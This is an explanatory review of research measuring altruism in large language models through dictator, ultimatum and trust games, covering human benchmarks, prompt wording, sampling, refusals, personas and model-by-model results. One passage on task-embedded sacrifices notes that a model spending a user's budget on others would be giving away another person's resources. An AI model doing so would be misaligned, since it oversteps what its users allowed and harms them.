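# Measuring altruism in large language models: dictator games, response formats and self-ratings

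## What does giving in a dictator game measure?

Experimenters use "altruism" to mean giving something up to benefit another person or group (Capraro, 2019, *The dual-process approach to human sociality*). Researchers now try to measure it in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mainly in two ways. They ask the model to divide a sum of money with someone who cannot object, which economists call the dictator game, or they ask it to rate how altruistic it is. Economists and psychologists first developed both methods to study people, and they still disagree about what the dictator game measures.

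### The game and the human benchmark

In a dictator game, an experimenter gives a player $100 and tells her she can pass any part of it to a stranger in another room. If she passes $30, she keeps $70, the stranger gets $30, and the game ends. The player with the money is the dictator, the stranger is the recipient, and the share she passes on (here 30%, or 0.3) is the allocation. Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998), in *Dictator game giving*, call the word "game" a bit of a misnomer, since only one person decides anything.

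A purely self-interested dictator, who cares only about having more money, would keep the whole $100. Each dollar she gives away costs her a dollar, and the recipient, who does not know who she is, cannot thank or punish her.

The dictator game derives from the ultimatum game, in which the recipient can refuse. The first player proposes a split of the money, and if the second player rejects it, both get nothing, so even a selfish proposer has a reason to be generous. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, write the proposer's problem as choosing the offer X, out of a total M, that maximizes u(M − X) × F(X), where u is the value she puts on money and F(X) is her estimate of the chance that the other player accepts. Suppose she is splitting $100, values money dollar for dollar, and thinks an offer of $10 has a 30% chance of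 acceptance and an offer of $40 a 95% chance. The low offer is worth $27 to her on average (0.30 × $90) and the high one $57 (0.95 × $60), so she would offer $40 rather than $10 even if she were purely selfish. In the dictator game, the recipient can't refuse, so F(X) is always 1 and the best selfish offer is zero. This makes the game attractive for measuring altruism, because fear of refusal is no longer a reason to give.

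Studies in the same literature also use two related games. In a public goods game, players each decide how much of their money to put into a common pot, and the experimenter multiplies the total and divides it equally among all the players. In a trust game, one player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies the amount, and the second player decides how much to send back.

People give more in dictator games than self-interest predicts. *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments* (Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues, 1994) compared the ultimatum and dictator games, with and without real pay. With pay, proposers offered significantly more when the other player could refuse, so a taste for fairness cannot by itself explain ultimatum offers. Yet in the $10 dictator game, where the other player could not refuse, 79% of dictators still gave something, 20% gave half, and the most common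 gift was $3, according to figures reported by Bolton and colleagues. The shares given did not differ significantly between the $5 and $10 games.

The usual human benchmark comes from *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011), a meta-study that pooled 616 versions of the experiment. Dictators gave about 28% of the money on average, but few gave close to that amount, because choices cluster at nothing and exactly half. *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) cites a lower figure from a 2003 survey, in which the mean gift was usually about 20% and more than 60% of people gave something. Both averages combine experiments that differ in their instructions, their recipients and the source of the money, and those details greatly affect how much people give.

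### Reasons to give besides altruism

Different motives can lead a dictator to give the same $30. She may want the recipient to have more. She may think that a windfall ought to be shared, whoever the other person is, or dislike unequal outcomes in themselves (inequality aversion). She may enjoy the act of giving (the "warm glow"), want to see herself as a decent person, or want the experimenter to see her that way.

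The instructions themselves can suggest the fairness norm. Forsythe and colleagues told their subjects that a sum "has been provisionally allocated to each pair", and Hoffman and colleagues objected that this wording makes the money seem to belong to both players. In their own dictator games, they recast the dictator as a seller who names a price that the buyer must pay. In some sessions sellers were chosen at random; in others the role went to the highest scorers on a current-events quiz, and the instructions described it as earned. Sellers who had earned the role gave significantly less, although the rules and stakes were the same and only their claim to the money differed.

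Concern for appearances is harder to isolate. Andreoni and Bernheim (2009) did so by having dictators divide $20 in front of an audience, while chance sometimes overrode the decision and gave the recipient nothing. If a recipient got nothing, the audience could not tell whether the dictator or chance was responsible. When an override was more likely, more dictators chose to give nothing and fewer split the money equally. Dictators who cared only about the recipient would have had no reason to change their choice as the odds changed.

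Hoffman and colleagues also hid the decision from the experimenter. Each dictator took an unmarked envelope to the back of the room and opened it inside a large cardboard box. Most envelopes held ten one-dollar bills and ten blank slips of paper. The dictator kept any ten items and sealed the other ten inside, so every returned envelope felt equally thick. A few envelopes had held only paper from the start, so a recipient who found no money could not be sure that a dictator had kept it. Under this "double-blind" procedure, two-thirds of the 36 dictators gave nothing and 84% gave at most $1. Two gave half, and one gave $9.

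They concluded that people give in these games mainly because of what they expect others to think, not because of a private taste for equity. That inference is open to doubt, because their procedure changed several things at once, including the instructions, and a third of the dictators still gave money that nobody could trace to them. Bolton and colleagues directly tested whether the experimenter's observation matters and found no effect. They attributed the differences between studies to the written instructions and the context these created. On either account, how much people give depends heavily on the set-up.

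Subjects may also guess what the experimenter hopes to find and supply it, which psychologists call a demand effect. Experiments on people suggest that this effect is modest. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, deliberately induced it. In a dictator game, for instance, they told some participants that they expected them to give more than they normally would. Across 11 standard tasks, the bounds they estimated averaged 0.13 standard deviations. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* describes a similar test on 2,254 people, and one of its experiments was a dictator game. Telling participants the hypothesis changed what they believed the study was about but did not detectably change what they did. Small demand effects do not rule out the concern for appearances that Hoffman and colleagues had in mind,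 because a subject who wants to look decent may give more without knowing the hypothesis.

### What happens when dictators can also take

The strongest challenge to reading gifts as altruism came from experiments that also let dictators take money. Bardsley, in work that began circulating in 2005, let dictators give up to seven units of money or take up to two from the recipient, and found that the chance to take made people less willing to give. List extended the design with students at the University of Maryland. Everyone received $5, and each dictator received another $5. In the baseline version, the dictator could give the recipient any part of the extra $5. In the second version she could also take $1 from the recipient, and in the third she could take up to $5. The fourth version had the same options as the third, but both players first earned their money by sorting and handling mail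 for half an hour.

| Version in List's experiment | Dictators | Share who gave something | Mean transfer to recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5, or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give up to $5, or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| The same, with earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

Adding one option to take money halved the share of dictators who gave, and letting them take as much as they could give nearly eliminated giving. This is hard to reconcile with any theory in which dictators only weigh their own final payoff against the recipient's. Someone who gives $1 because she prefers that result to giving nothing should still prefer it when a more selfish option is added. List's explanation is that the available options change what giving nothing means. It is the greediest choice when dictators can only give, but it visibly shows restraint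 when they can also take.

The dictators did not behave like pure egoists either. Some of those who could have taken the full $5 took less, and when both sides had earned their money, 66% neither gave nor took. They held back, whether out of concern for the recipient or respect for what people had worked for, and a count of gifts would not show this restraint.

List's baseline group was small, but other data also show the effect. Engel's meta-study had reported no significant effect of a taking option, but Zhang and Ortmann (2014) found a problem in how it coded that option. Their reanalysis found a large and significant drop in giving and confirmed the meta-study's other results. Combining several of these changes can bring giving close to the selfish prediction. *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera* (Buchanan, 2017) cites an experiment by Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren in which dictators who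 were anonymous, had earned the money and played for high stakes kept everything 97% of the time.

People may also give less when the money is real. In 1986, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler ran a forerunner of the game in which students chose between splitting $20 equally and keeping $18 of it. Three-quarters chose the equal split, but they had only about a one in twenty chance of being paid. *Paying 1 or nothing in dictator games* (2024) lists several studies in which people gave less when the payoffs were real and two that found no difference. Any such effect matters for language models because they never receive the money they divide.

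A dictator's allocation shows how much a person gives in a particular set-up, and it can be compared with other allocations from the same set-up. Treating it as a measure of how altruistic the person is across situations requires further evidence, above all that the person gives similarly when the wording and the options change.

### Choices and self-descriptions

The allocation is a behavioural measure, a score computed from what someone chooses in a game or scenario. A stated measure uses what people say about themselves, usually by asking them to rate how far they agree with a sentence such as "I like to help strangers". People can give themselves a high rating without giving anything up, so stated measures are especially open to social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. The anonymity experiments suggest that this bias can affect choices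 too. The two kinds of score can differ, and a person may honestly misjudge her own generosity.

### How a chat model produces an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. This is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. If the model gives a token a raw score z, the token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model asked for an allocation writes "50" with probability 70% and "30" with probability 30%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds, from 7:3 to 49:9, so "50" comes up about 84% of the time. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable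 token, so a researcher who asks a hundred times sees "50" on practically every run and can't tell that "30" had a 30% probability at temperature 1. Even at temperature 1, a hundred answers are repeated draws from one model and are not equivalent to answers from a hundred people.

The probabilities come from training. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. They then usually train it on human feedback. People compare alternative answers, and the developers adjust the model to make the preferred kind more likely. If the raters like answers that sound fair and considerate, this step could raise both the allocations and the self-ratings.

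The text the model receives matters too. A developer or researcher can place standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message. These may assign the model a persona, such as a selfish trader or a nurse. Researchers also set the response format, which can be free text, a bare number, a choice from listed options, or JSON (labelled fields that a program can read).

Finally, a model can write out its reasoning before answering. This text is called a chain of thought, and a researcher can ask for it with a phrase as simple as "think step by step". Reasoning models produce it without being asked because their developers trained them to reason at length before answering, often in text hidden from the user. Generation length is the number of tokens, visible or hidden, that come before the answer. For the same allocation, it can range from zero, when a model replies with only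 a number, to the thousands of tokens a reasoning model may write first.

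## How is the game put to a chat model?

Researchers present the whole dictator game to a language model as text. The prompt either states or leaves out each condition that experimenters varied in the human studies, such as who receives the money and whether the dictator earned it.

### The prompt

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a prompt of about fifty words to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that anyone can download.

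| Part | Wording | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Role, in the system prompt | "You are a decision maker." | Gives the model a part to play but no personality. Adding "generous" or "selfish" turns it into a persona. |
| Recipient, also in the system prompt | "You are paired with another player." | Introduces someone to receive the money |
| Task and sum | "Your role is to decide how to divide $100." | Sets the amount to split |
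| Answer instruction | "Please output ONLY an integer x" | Makes the response format a bare number, with no text before it |
| Meaning of the number | x goes to the other player, and the model keeps 100 − x | Fixes which of the two shares counts as the allocation |

The prompt doesn't specify whether the other player can refuse the split, whether that player is a person, where the $100 came from or whether anyone will pay it. Human subjects learn these things from the instructions and the room around them, but a model has only the text and what it learned in training, so a single verb could matter. "Divide" may suggest an equal split more strongly than "give" does, much as Hoffman and colleagues thought "provisionally allocated" suggested shared ownership.

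Zhang and colleagues also wrote eight variations of their generous and selfish prompts to avoid depending on one phrasing. The variations change the sum to $20, $70 or $128, swap in words such as "prosocial" and "egoistic", or describe the gift as a payment that the other player receives.

Other prompts are much longer. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025) mainly reuses instructions from an earlier experiment on people and adds a persona made up of numerical scores for traits such as risk aversion. There is no standard prompt. Gai et al. registered experiments in July 2026 on how such design choices affect models' answers (*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, 2026).

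### Sampling, extraction and refusals

The researcher next chooses the sampling settings, mainly the temperature, and the number of runs. Each run normally starts a new conversation, because a model may repeat its earlier answers if they are in the same conversation. A program then extracts a number from each reply and converts it to an allocation. This is easy when the reply is a bare number, but the program can extract the wrong number from free text. If the reply is "I would keep $60 and give them $40", a program that takes the first amount records the share given as 0.6 instead of 0.4.

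Zhang and colleagues calculate the average gift from the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer, instead of running the game repeatedly. They take the ten most likely tokens, keep those that are valid gifts between zero and the full sum, and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1 before averaging. Suppose "50" has a probability of 60%, "40" has 20%, "30" has 10% and "0" has 4%, and the other likely tokens are words. The valid answers add up to 94%, and the average gift is (0.60 × 50 + 0.20 × 40 + 0.10 × 30 + 0.04 × 0) / 0.94, or $43.62. The average from sampling at temperature 1 would approach nearly the same figure after very many runs.

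This method requires access to the probabilities, and each possible gift must be a single token for the model. The number must also come first in the answer, which rules out reasoning models.

Some replies contain no usable allocation. A model may write that it is an AI and has no use for money, discuss fairness without choosing, or name more than the available sum. How researchers handle these replies can change the result. Suppose a model is given $100 to divide, gives away $50 in 80 of 100 runs, and declines to choose in the other 20. The mean gift is $50 if the refusals are left out and $40 if they are counted as zero, but counting them as zero treats unwillingness to play as greed. Repeating the question until the model names a number would probably also give a mean of about $50, while hiding the fact that it refused a fifth of the time. It is more informative to report the refusal rate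 along with the lowest and highest possible means, which here are $40 if every refusal is counted as zero and $60 if every refusal is counted as a gift of the full $100.

Leaving out refusals distorts results most when they are more common in one condition than in another. For example, a model might refuse half the time when the prompt assigns a selfish persona and never refuse otherwise. The remaining answers in the persona condition would come only from runs in which the model went along with the persona, so the persona's effect would look larger than it is. Reading first-token probabilities has the same weakness, because rescaling them to cover only numbers drops the probability of "I", the likely start of "I cannot".

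### What does the model give up?

Altruism means giving something up, so a dictator game with a model may involve no altruism, however large the gift. A person who gives away $30 goes home with $30 less, but a model that writes "30" has no money to lose. Its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, are also the same afterwards whichever answer it gave.

Tim Johnson and Nick Obradovich tried to give the models a real stake in the game. In late 2022 and early 2023 they ran dictator games with several OpenAI models, with payoffs in tokens, the units in which OpenAI sold its models' output. Each payoff was a promise to buy that many tokens of the model's services. They posted a preprint in January 2023 and published the work in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 as *Testing for completions that simulate altruism in early language models*.

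The experiment began with a non-social test, in which the model chose its own payoff from a range and no one else was involved. Only text-davinci-003, the most advanced model, chose the maximum in most trials (92%). Without this check, the dictator game would be hard to interpret, because a model that picks numbers haphazardly could look generous.

In the dictator games, the recipient was another AI agent, the human experimenter or an anonymous charity. Text-davinci-003 was the most generous of the models and shared at rates similar to those of people playing with other people. It gave substantially less to the experimenter or the charity than to other AI agents, though one would expect the reverse from a model that had merely learned to sound charitable. When nobody else was involved, it usually took the maximum for itself, so its gifts can't be explained by a general habit of writing middling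 numbers.

The published paper adds several checks. The results were similar when Johnson and Obradovich repeated the experiments, rephrased the prompts, changed the model's settings, used other currencies and tested the later model GPT-4. Telling the model to ignore past research on dictator and ultimatum games made little difference, so recall of that research probably doesn't fully explain the results. Telling it to focus on the needs of particular participants changed its answers noticeably. The paper is also more cautious than the preprint, which reported evidence of behavior consistent with altruism in an AI agent, whereas the published title refers only to "completions" (the text a model generates to continue a prompt) that "simulate" altruism.

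### Real and hypothetical stakes

These dictator games don't show whether using real tokens mattered. Johnson and Obradovich tested this in *Measuring an artificial intelligence agent's trust in humans using machine incentives* (2022), with trust games between text-davinci-003 and Johnson, who paid with his own money.

The model had to write "A" or "B". If it wrote "B", Johnson would buy a fixed number of tokens, X. If it wrote "A", he would choose how many to buy, from none to 3X. "A" was therefore the better option only if the model could trust him to buy more than X. In the real version, the model was told that he "will buy" the tokens. In the hypothetical version, it was told to "imagine" that he "hypothetically will buy" them, and he bought nothing.

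The researchers asked each question once for each of 110 values of X, from $5.30 to $16.20 in ten-cent steps. At $0.02 per 1,000 tokens, these amounts would buy 265,000 to 810,000 tokens. In a parallel non-social task, a randomizing device replaced Johnson's decision. The table shows how often the model chose the uncertain option, "A".

| Version | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
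| Trust game, real tokens | 103 of 110 (94%) | 77 of 110 (70%) |
| Trust game, hypothetical tokens | 26 of 110 (24%) | 45 of 110 (41%) |
| Randomizing device, real tokens | 0 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
| Randomizing device, hypothetical tokens | 10 of 110 (9%) | 3 of 110 (3%) |

The model showed more trust when something was at stake than when nothing was, the reverse of what one might expect. The randomizing-device results show that it did not generally favor uncertainty or the letter "A". Five of the 880 replies named neither letter clearly, too few to affect the comparison.

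The gap between real and hypothetical tokens fell from 70 percentage points in the first experiment to 29 in the second. In the first, the two trust-game prompts also differed in incidental ways. For example, only the real version opened with "Currently". The researchers removed these differences for the second experiment but also automated the questioning, so the cause of the drop is uncertain. Incidental wording may have produced much of the original gap.

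The payment itself could not have affected the answers, because the model received only a sentence, and Johnson was still buying the tokens when the paper came out. The model would have computed the same probabilities from that sentence if he had never intended to pay. The experiment therefore compares the effect of promising a payment with the effect of asking the model to suppose one.

Human subjects also decide before they are paid, so their choices depend on what they believe about a promise. This is the best argument for treating token stakes like the money in a human experiment. Economists need a subject to prefer more money to less, whatever money feels like to the subject, and the non-social test checks for that preference. Paying the model as promised also means the researcher doesn't lie to it, which follows the usual rule against deception in experimental economics.

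The objection is that nobody has shown the model is worse off with fewer tokens. The purchase brings revenue to OpenAI and gives Johnson more use of the model, but it benefits the model only if running more often is good for it or if it wants to run more often. Choosing the largest payoff doesn't establish either, because a model could learn from human writing that people who choose their own payoff pick the highest. It could then do the same with any currency, which fits the similar results with other currencies.

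Other experiments confirm that models can treat imaginary payoffs consistently. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered models choices between a certain sum and a gamble, such as $5 for sure or a 10% chance of $100, which is worth $10 on average. With its reasoning switched on, the small model Qwen3-4B almost always took the option with the higher average value, although nobody promised to pay it. Models without reasoning more often broke basic rules of consistent choice, such as the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. The non-social test is therefore worth running on every model, because some may not treat a larger number as a larger payoff, though passing it doesn't show that a smaller payoff is a loss for the model.

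*Artificial Effort* (2026) calls promises of money to a model "verbal monetary incentives." The wording of such promises can affect behavior whether or not anyone pays. In simulated ultimatum games by Kitadai and colleagues, cited in *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents*, results came closer to human ones when the prompt specified how much participants would receive and did not explicitly tell them to maximize profit. Raising the promised amount may have little effect, however. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), GPT-4o's average choices in a cooperation game barely changed when a point was worth $5,000 instead of $50.

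A sacrifice is more convincing when it interferes with what the model is trying to do. *HarvestBench* (2026) puts models in a game where they can pay to avoid killing animals. Some ran over animals even when sparing them was free, a baseline that a single fixed price would not reveal. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, found that Claude Opus 4.8 showed more consideration for other models when it had to give up less to help them. This is evidence that sacrifices within a task can influence a model's choices in a way that resembles a trade-off. But in real use, the budget and the task usually belong to the user, so a model that spends them on someone else may be giving away another person's resources rather than its own.

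Token stakes make the procedure more honest, and the non-social test makes the results easier to interpret, but neither shows that the model sacrifices anything when it gives. Its allocation is best read as the split it produces when someone describes a dictator game to it.

### Why 100 answers are not 100 subjects

Replies from 100 runs of a prompt are repeated answers from one model and shouldn't be analyzed like answers from 100 people. Precision is usually measured by the standard error, which estimates how far a sample's mean is likely to be from the true mean. It equals the standard deviation of the answers divided by the square root of their number. If a model answers 50 every time, the standard deviation is zero, so the standard error is 0/√100 = 0. This result applies only to the model's response to this prompt at these settings. It does not show what the model would give if the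 sum were $20 or the recipient were a charity.

The researcher can change the standard error by changing the temperature, even with the same model and prompt. In the earlier example of a model that writes "50" 70% of the time and "30" otherwise at temperature 1, the mean gift is $44, with a standard error of about $0.92 for 100 runs. At temperature 0.5, the mean rises to $46.90 and the standard error falls to about $0.72. At temperature 0, the mean is $50 and the standard error is zero.

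To learn how a model responds to dictator games in general, a researcher has to vary the prompt. Suppose she writes ten versions and runs each 100 times. The model always gives $50 on five of them, $30 on three and $10 on two, so the overall mean is $36. If she treats the 1,000 answers as independent, the standard error is about $0.49 and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly $35 to $37. But the repeated answers to each prompt add no information, so she has only ten observations. The standard error calculated from the ten prompt means is about $5.20, and the interval runs from roughly $24 to $48.

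Real answers to the same prompt usually vary somewhat, and a standard statistical formula accounts for this. If each prompt has m answers and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt, n answers carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. In the example ρ is 1, so 1,000 answers count as 10. If ρ were 0.5, they would count as about 20. More prompts would help, but more runs per prompt would add little. The same limit applies to the method of Zhang and colleagues, which gives the model's average for a prompt without sampling, because that average is still one observation.

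Johnson and Obradovich acknowledge the issue in their trust-game paper, describing text-davinci-003 as a single participant (n = 1). Varying the stakes gave them 110 different prompts per condition, but these differed only in the number of tokens at stake. Their significance tests compare the conditions as if each answer were independent. The tests show that the model answers the real and hypothetical wordings differently, but not how it would respond to other ways of promising or imagining a payment, because each experiment used only one wording of each.

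The same problem affects comparisons with people. In Engel's human data, the variation comes from different dictators, many of whom gave nothing or exactly half. A model that writes "0" in half its runs and "50" in the rest may produce a similar chart, but that variation is within one model, not between a selfish subject and a fair-minded one. A claim about language models in general needs many models as well as many prompts, and models are not fully independent if they come from the same developer or were trained on much of the same text.

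## How much do models give, and how far does wording move it?

When a prompt simply asks a chat model to divide some money, the most common answer is an even split, well above the average of 28% that people gave in Engel's meta-study. But the amount changes easily. One model proposes about 1% for the recipient when it advises the player and about 45% when it is the player. A second model gives more than a quarter of the money in one study and almost nothing in another.

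### Early results and personas

In *Playing games with GPT*, Brookins and DeBacker (2024) gave the dictator game to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and found that it leaned towards fair splits more than human participants did. Brookins and DeBacker first circulated this result in 2023, and others soon reported similar ones. Ma (2024), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, cites Mei and colleagues' *A Turing test of whether AI bots are behaviorally similar to humans* (2024) for the finding that models sometimes favor fairness more than people do.

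In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2024) tested whether a role could change this default. They wrote 15 role prompts for GPT-3.5, three in each of five groups. They combined each prompt with 30 random settings of incidental features, such as whether the prompt was in capitals, which pronoun it used for the other player and whether it asked for an explanation. They ran the resulting 450 "participants" on three versions of the model. Their score, cooperation frequency, runs from 0 to 1, but it is not necessarily the share of the money that the model gave away.

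| Group | Example of a role | Mean score | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | "a selfless philanthropist" | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Cooperative | "a helpful and cooperative individual" | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Control | "a helpful assistant", or no role at all | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Selfish | "a cunning strategist" | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Competitive | "a ruthless equities trader" | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The roles clearly changed the model's choices as intended, but the instructions told it to make decisions consistent with its role. The experiment therefore tests whether GPT-3.5 can turn a description of a person into a fitting choice, not how altruistic it is by default. The control score is hard to interpret too, because the instructions told every participant that the goal was to earn money for itself. Phelps and Russell also dropped replies in which the model refused to play or made an invalid choice. The control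 group lost the most, keeping 1,469 replies compared with 1,586 to 1,615 in each of the other groups.

Marginal Revolution's *Behavioral Economics and ChatGPT* (2023) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 played the dictator game as 148 characters from fiction, making 888 decisions. For characters from the 17th century, 41% of the decisions were selfish, compared with 21% for characters from the 21st. Human players made selfish decisions 51% of the time. The experiment can't show whether the trend reflects a real change in how authors wrote their characters or only GPT-4's assumptions about earlier centuries.

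Ma tested personas whose descriptions were much less related to generosity. The ten models were GPT-4o and nine open models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-3 families, and each played the game 10,000 times. For each trial, the program randomly drew values for nine demographic traits, such as age, education and occupation, and one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. It also drew a sum between $10 and $100, a relationship to the recipient, and whether the game allowed taking money.

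These personas had no consistent effect. A female persona raised giving, as human studies predict, in four of the ten models. Age had the predicted effect in none. Ma checked 14 factors, including features of the game. GPT-4o matched the human pattern on two and Llama-3.1-405B on ten. Larger models were not reliably more human-like than smaller ones from the same family.

The situation affected giving more consistently than the persona did. Eight of the ten models gave more to a stranger they would meet after the game than to one they would never meet, and six gave more to a friend. Seven transferred less when they could also take money, as List found in people.

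Most of the models' gifts were either nothing or exactly half. Human gifts cluster there too. Ma cites Engel's finding that 36% of people gave nothing, 17% gave half and 5% gave everything. The other human gifts were spread over the amounts in between, which most of the models rarely chose. One weakness of the study is that Ma analyzed only the trials in which the model correctly calculated both players' payoffs. Llama-3.1-70B did so in 96% of its trials but Qwen2.5-7B in only 5%, so the results for the weakest models come from a small and possibly unusual fraction of their answers.

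More detailed personas don't help much either. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models short biographies of 60 fictional Americans, taken from a dataset that NVIDIA had built to match US demographics. One described a 54-year-old secretary with "Southern charm" and an occasional competitive streak. The researchers collected about 25,000 answers from each model. The persona explained about 65% of the variation in the answers of Google's Gemma 3, but no more than 6% in any of the other six models.

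Cook and colleagues report that models with a persona generally still favored fairly even splits and explained them in the persona's terms. For example, Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant called Kathleen, offered 45% and wrote about balance and professional values. Without a persona, though, it offered about 22% on average when the prompt addressed it as the player and asked for a reason, so the persona may have changed the offer as well as the explanation.

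This result probably differs from Phelps and Russell's because the personas differ in how strongly they imply an answer. "Selfless philanthropist" strongly implies a generous gift, but a job title and a home town do not. Listing demographic traits will not make a simulated population give as a varied group of people would.

### The pull towards an even split

Most of these studies used only one or a few sets of instructions and paid little attention to the system prompt. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the instructions and the system prompt matter in eight models: DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3 Haiku, Grok 3 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x7B.

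They wrote ten neutral versions of the task by hand. One begins "Assume, you have" a certain sum and asks the model to decide how to distribute it "between you and a participant". They then varied three things, one at a time, with eight variants of each:

- The system prompt was empty, a short line such as "You are a helpful assistant", or one of four long prompts associated with the DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini chatbots.
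- The amount was low, high or odd, in some cases with 10 or 20 decimal places.
- The unit was a currency, written in various ways, or something else of value, such as liters of water or kilograms of rice.

While one of these changed, the others stayed at their defaults, which were the "helpful assistant" line, the number 10 and the dollar sign. Each model answered each of the ten wordings ten times, giving up to 100 answers per setting. The models replied in free text, and each then converted its own reply to JSON that recorded the amounts kept and given, or a refusal. Einwiller and colleagues left out refusals and invalid records.

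Most of the models centered on a 50/50 split whatever the system prompt, amount or unit. When they didn't split evenly, they usually gave more than half. Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the money, which few people do. Qwen was the exception and kept more for itself more often than the others did.

The short system prompts had little effect, except on Mixtral. Among the long ones, DeepSeek's prompt made DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Llama markedly more generous, and Grok's did the same for Gemini, GPT and Llama. Claude's long prompt produced no significant change, so length alone can't explain the effect. Einwiller and colleagues did not isolate which sentences were responsible. They also list Llama both among the models that shifted and among those that did not. They plotted the distributions but gave no table of averages, so the size of each shift is hard to check.

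Commercial chatbots usually run with a long system prompt, while most experiments use a single line or none. An experiment may therefore underestimate how much the same model would give in a chatbot, even if the researcher describes the game in exactly the words a user would use.

Gemini was far more generous when the prompt used "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin". This was the clearest case of a shift that preferences about money can't explain, because both names refer to the same currency. To a language model, though, they are different tokens that appear in different kinds of text. Gemini also gave away a larger share as the amount grew, whereas people tend to give a smaller share. DeepSeek and Claude stayed close to an even split when the wording, amount or unit changed.

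Einwiller and colleagues suggest that models may give half because of biases from training, because they have no self-interest, or because fairness is a safe answer. The wording of the task may also contribute, since "distribute them between you and a participant" describes sharing and doesn't suggest that keeping everything would be normal. Some of the very generous answers could also be recording errors. If a model confused the two shares when reading its own reply, it would record a selfish split as a generous one, and no second judge checked the records.

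A model might also write "50" out of habit, without comparing what the two players end up with. Zhang and colleagues wrote a prompt that could separate habit from a concern for equal outcomes. In it, the other player receives only a quarter of what the model gives up from its $100. Giving up $80 leaves each player with $20, so a model that aims at equality should write 80. One that writes 50 keeps $50 and leaves the other player with $12.50.

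### A prompt that recommends keeping the money

Models give much less under a very different prompt. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) adapted the instructions of a 2011 experiment by Andersen and colleagues, who ran ultimatum games for up to 20,000 rupees in villages in Northeast India. Andersen's team had worded their instructions to draw low offers because they wanted to see how often people would refuse them.

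The version for models keeps the wording. After the rules of the dictator game, the prompt continues, "Notice that a proposer should offer the minimum possible amount to the receiver", and explains that this leaves the proposer with the most money possible. It also tells the model to respond as if it were human, promises private payment in cash, and asks for only a number.

Polachek and colleagues had ten models play both the dictator game and the ultimatum game, in which the recipient can refuse the offer. The stake was 20, 200, 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 rupees, and they told each model that it already had either no money or 493 rupees. They ran each of the 20 combinations of game, stake and wealth 150 times, for 3,000 replies per model.

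The table shows the recipient's average share in the dictator game across the five stakes, and the lowest and highest averages at any single stake.

| Model | Dictator game | Range across stakes | Ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 49% | 48–50% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 43–48% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 20–50% | 37% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 25–47% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 13–47% | 45% |
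| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 13–34% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 6–21% | 25% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 0.5–14% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3% | 0–10% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0–0.1% | 4% |

Two of these model names are doubtful. The paper calls one model GPT-5.1 and another Opus 4.1, but its list of model identifiers gives them as GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.

The models' average allocations in the dictator game ranged from nothing to almost half, so not all of them favoured an even split. Four of the ten models gave 15% or less. GPT-4 and GPT-4o still gave nearly half, even though they were told that the smallest possible offer would earn them the most. The instructions may have affected people too. In Andersen and colleagues' ultimatum game, human proposers offered about 19% on average, compared with the usual figure of around 40%, though the stakes and the setting were also unusual. Their experiment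 had no dictator game, so it provides no human figure to compare with the models' dictator-game allocations.

Only five of the ten models offered more in the ultimatum game, where the recipient can refuse, than in the dictator game: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so at every stake except the largest. A player who wants money has reason to offer more in the ultimatum game, never less, because a refusal leaves them with nothing. Polachek and colleagues conclude that the other five models failed to distinguish a game with possible retaliation from one without it.

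GPT-4 drops from 49% in the dictator game to 22% in the ultimatum game. It may have missed the danger of a refusal, or it may have followed the ultimatum prompt's longer argument for a small offer. That prompt argues that a recipient who wants money should accept any positive offer, "no matter how low", and that the proposer should therefore offer as little as possible. The dictator prompt makes the case for a small offer more briefly. Testing which explanation is right would require a version of each game without any advice.

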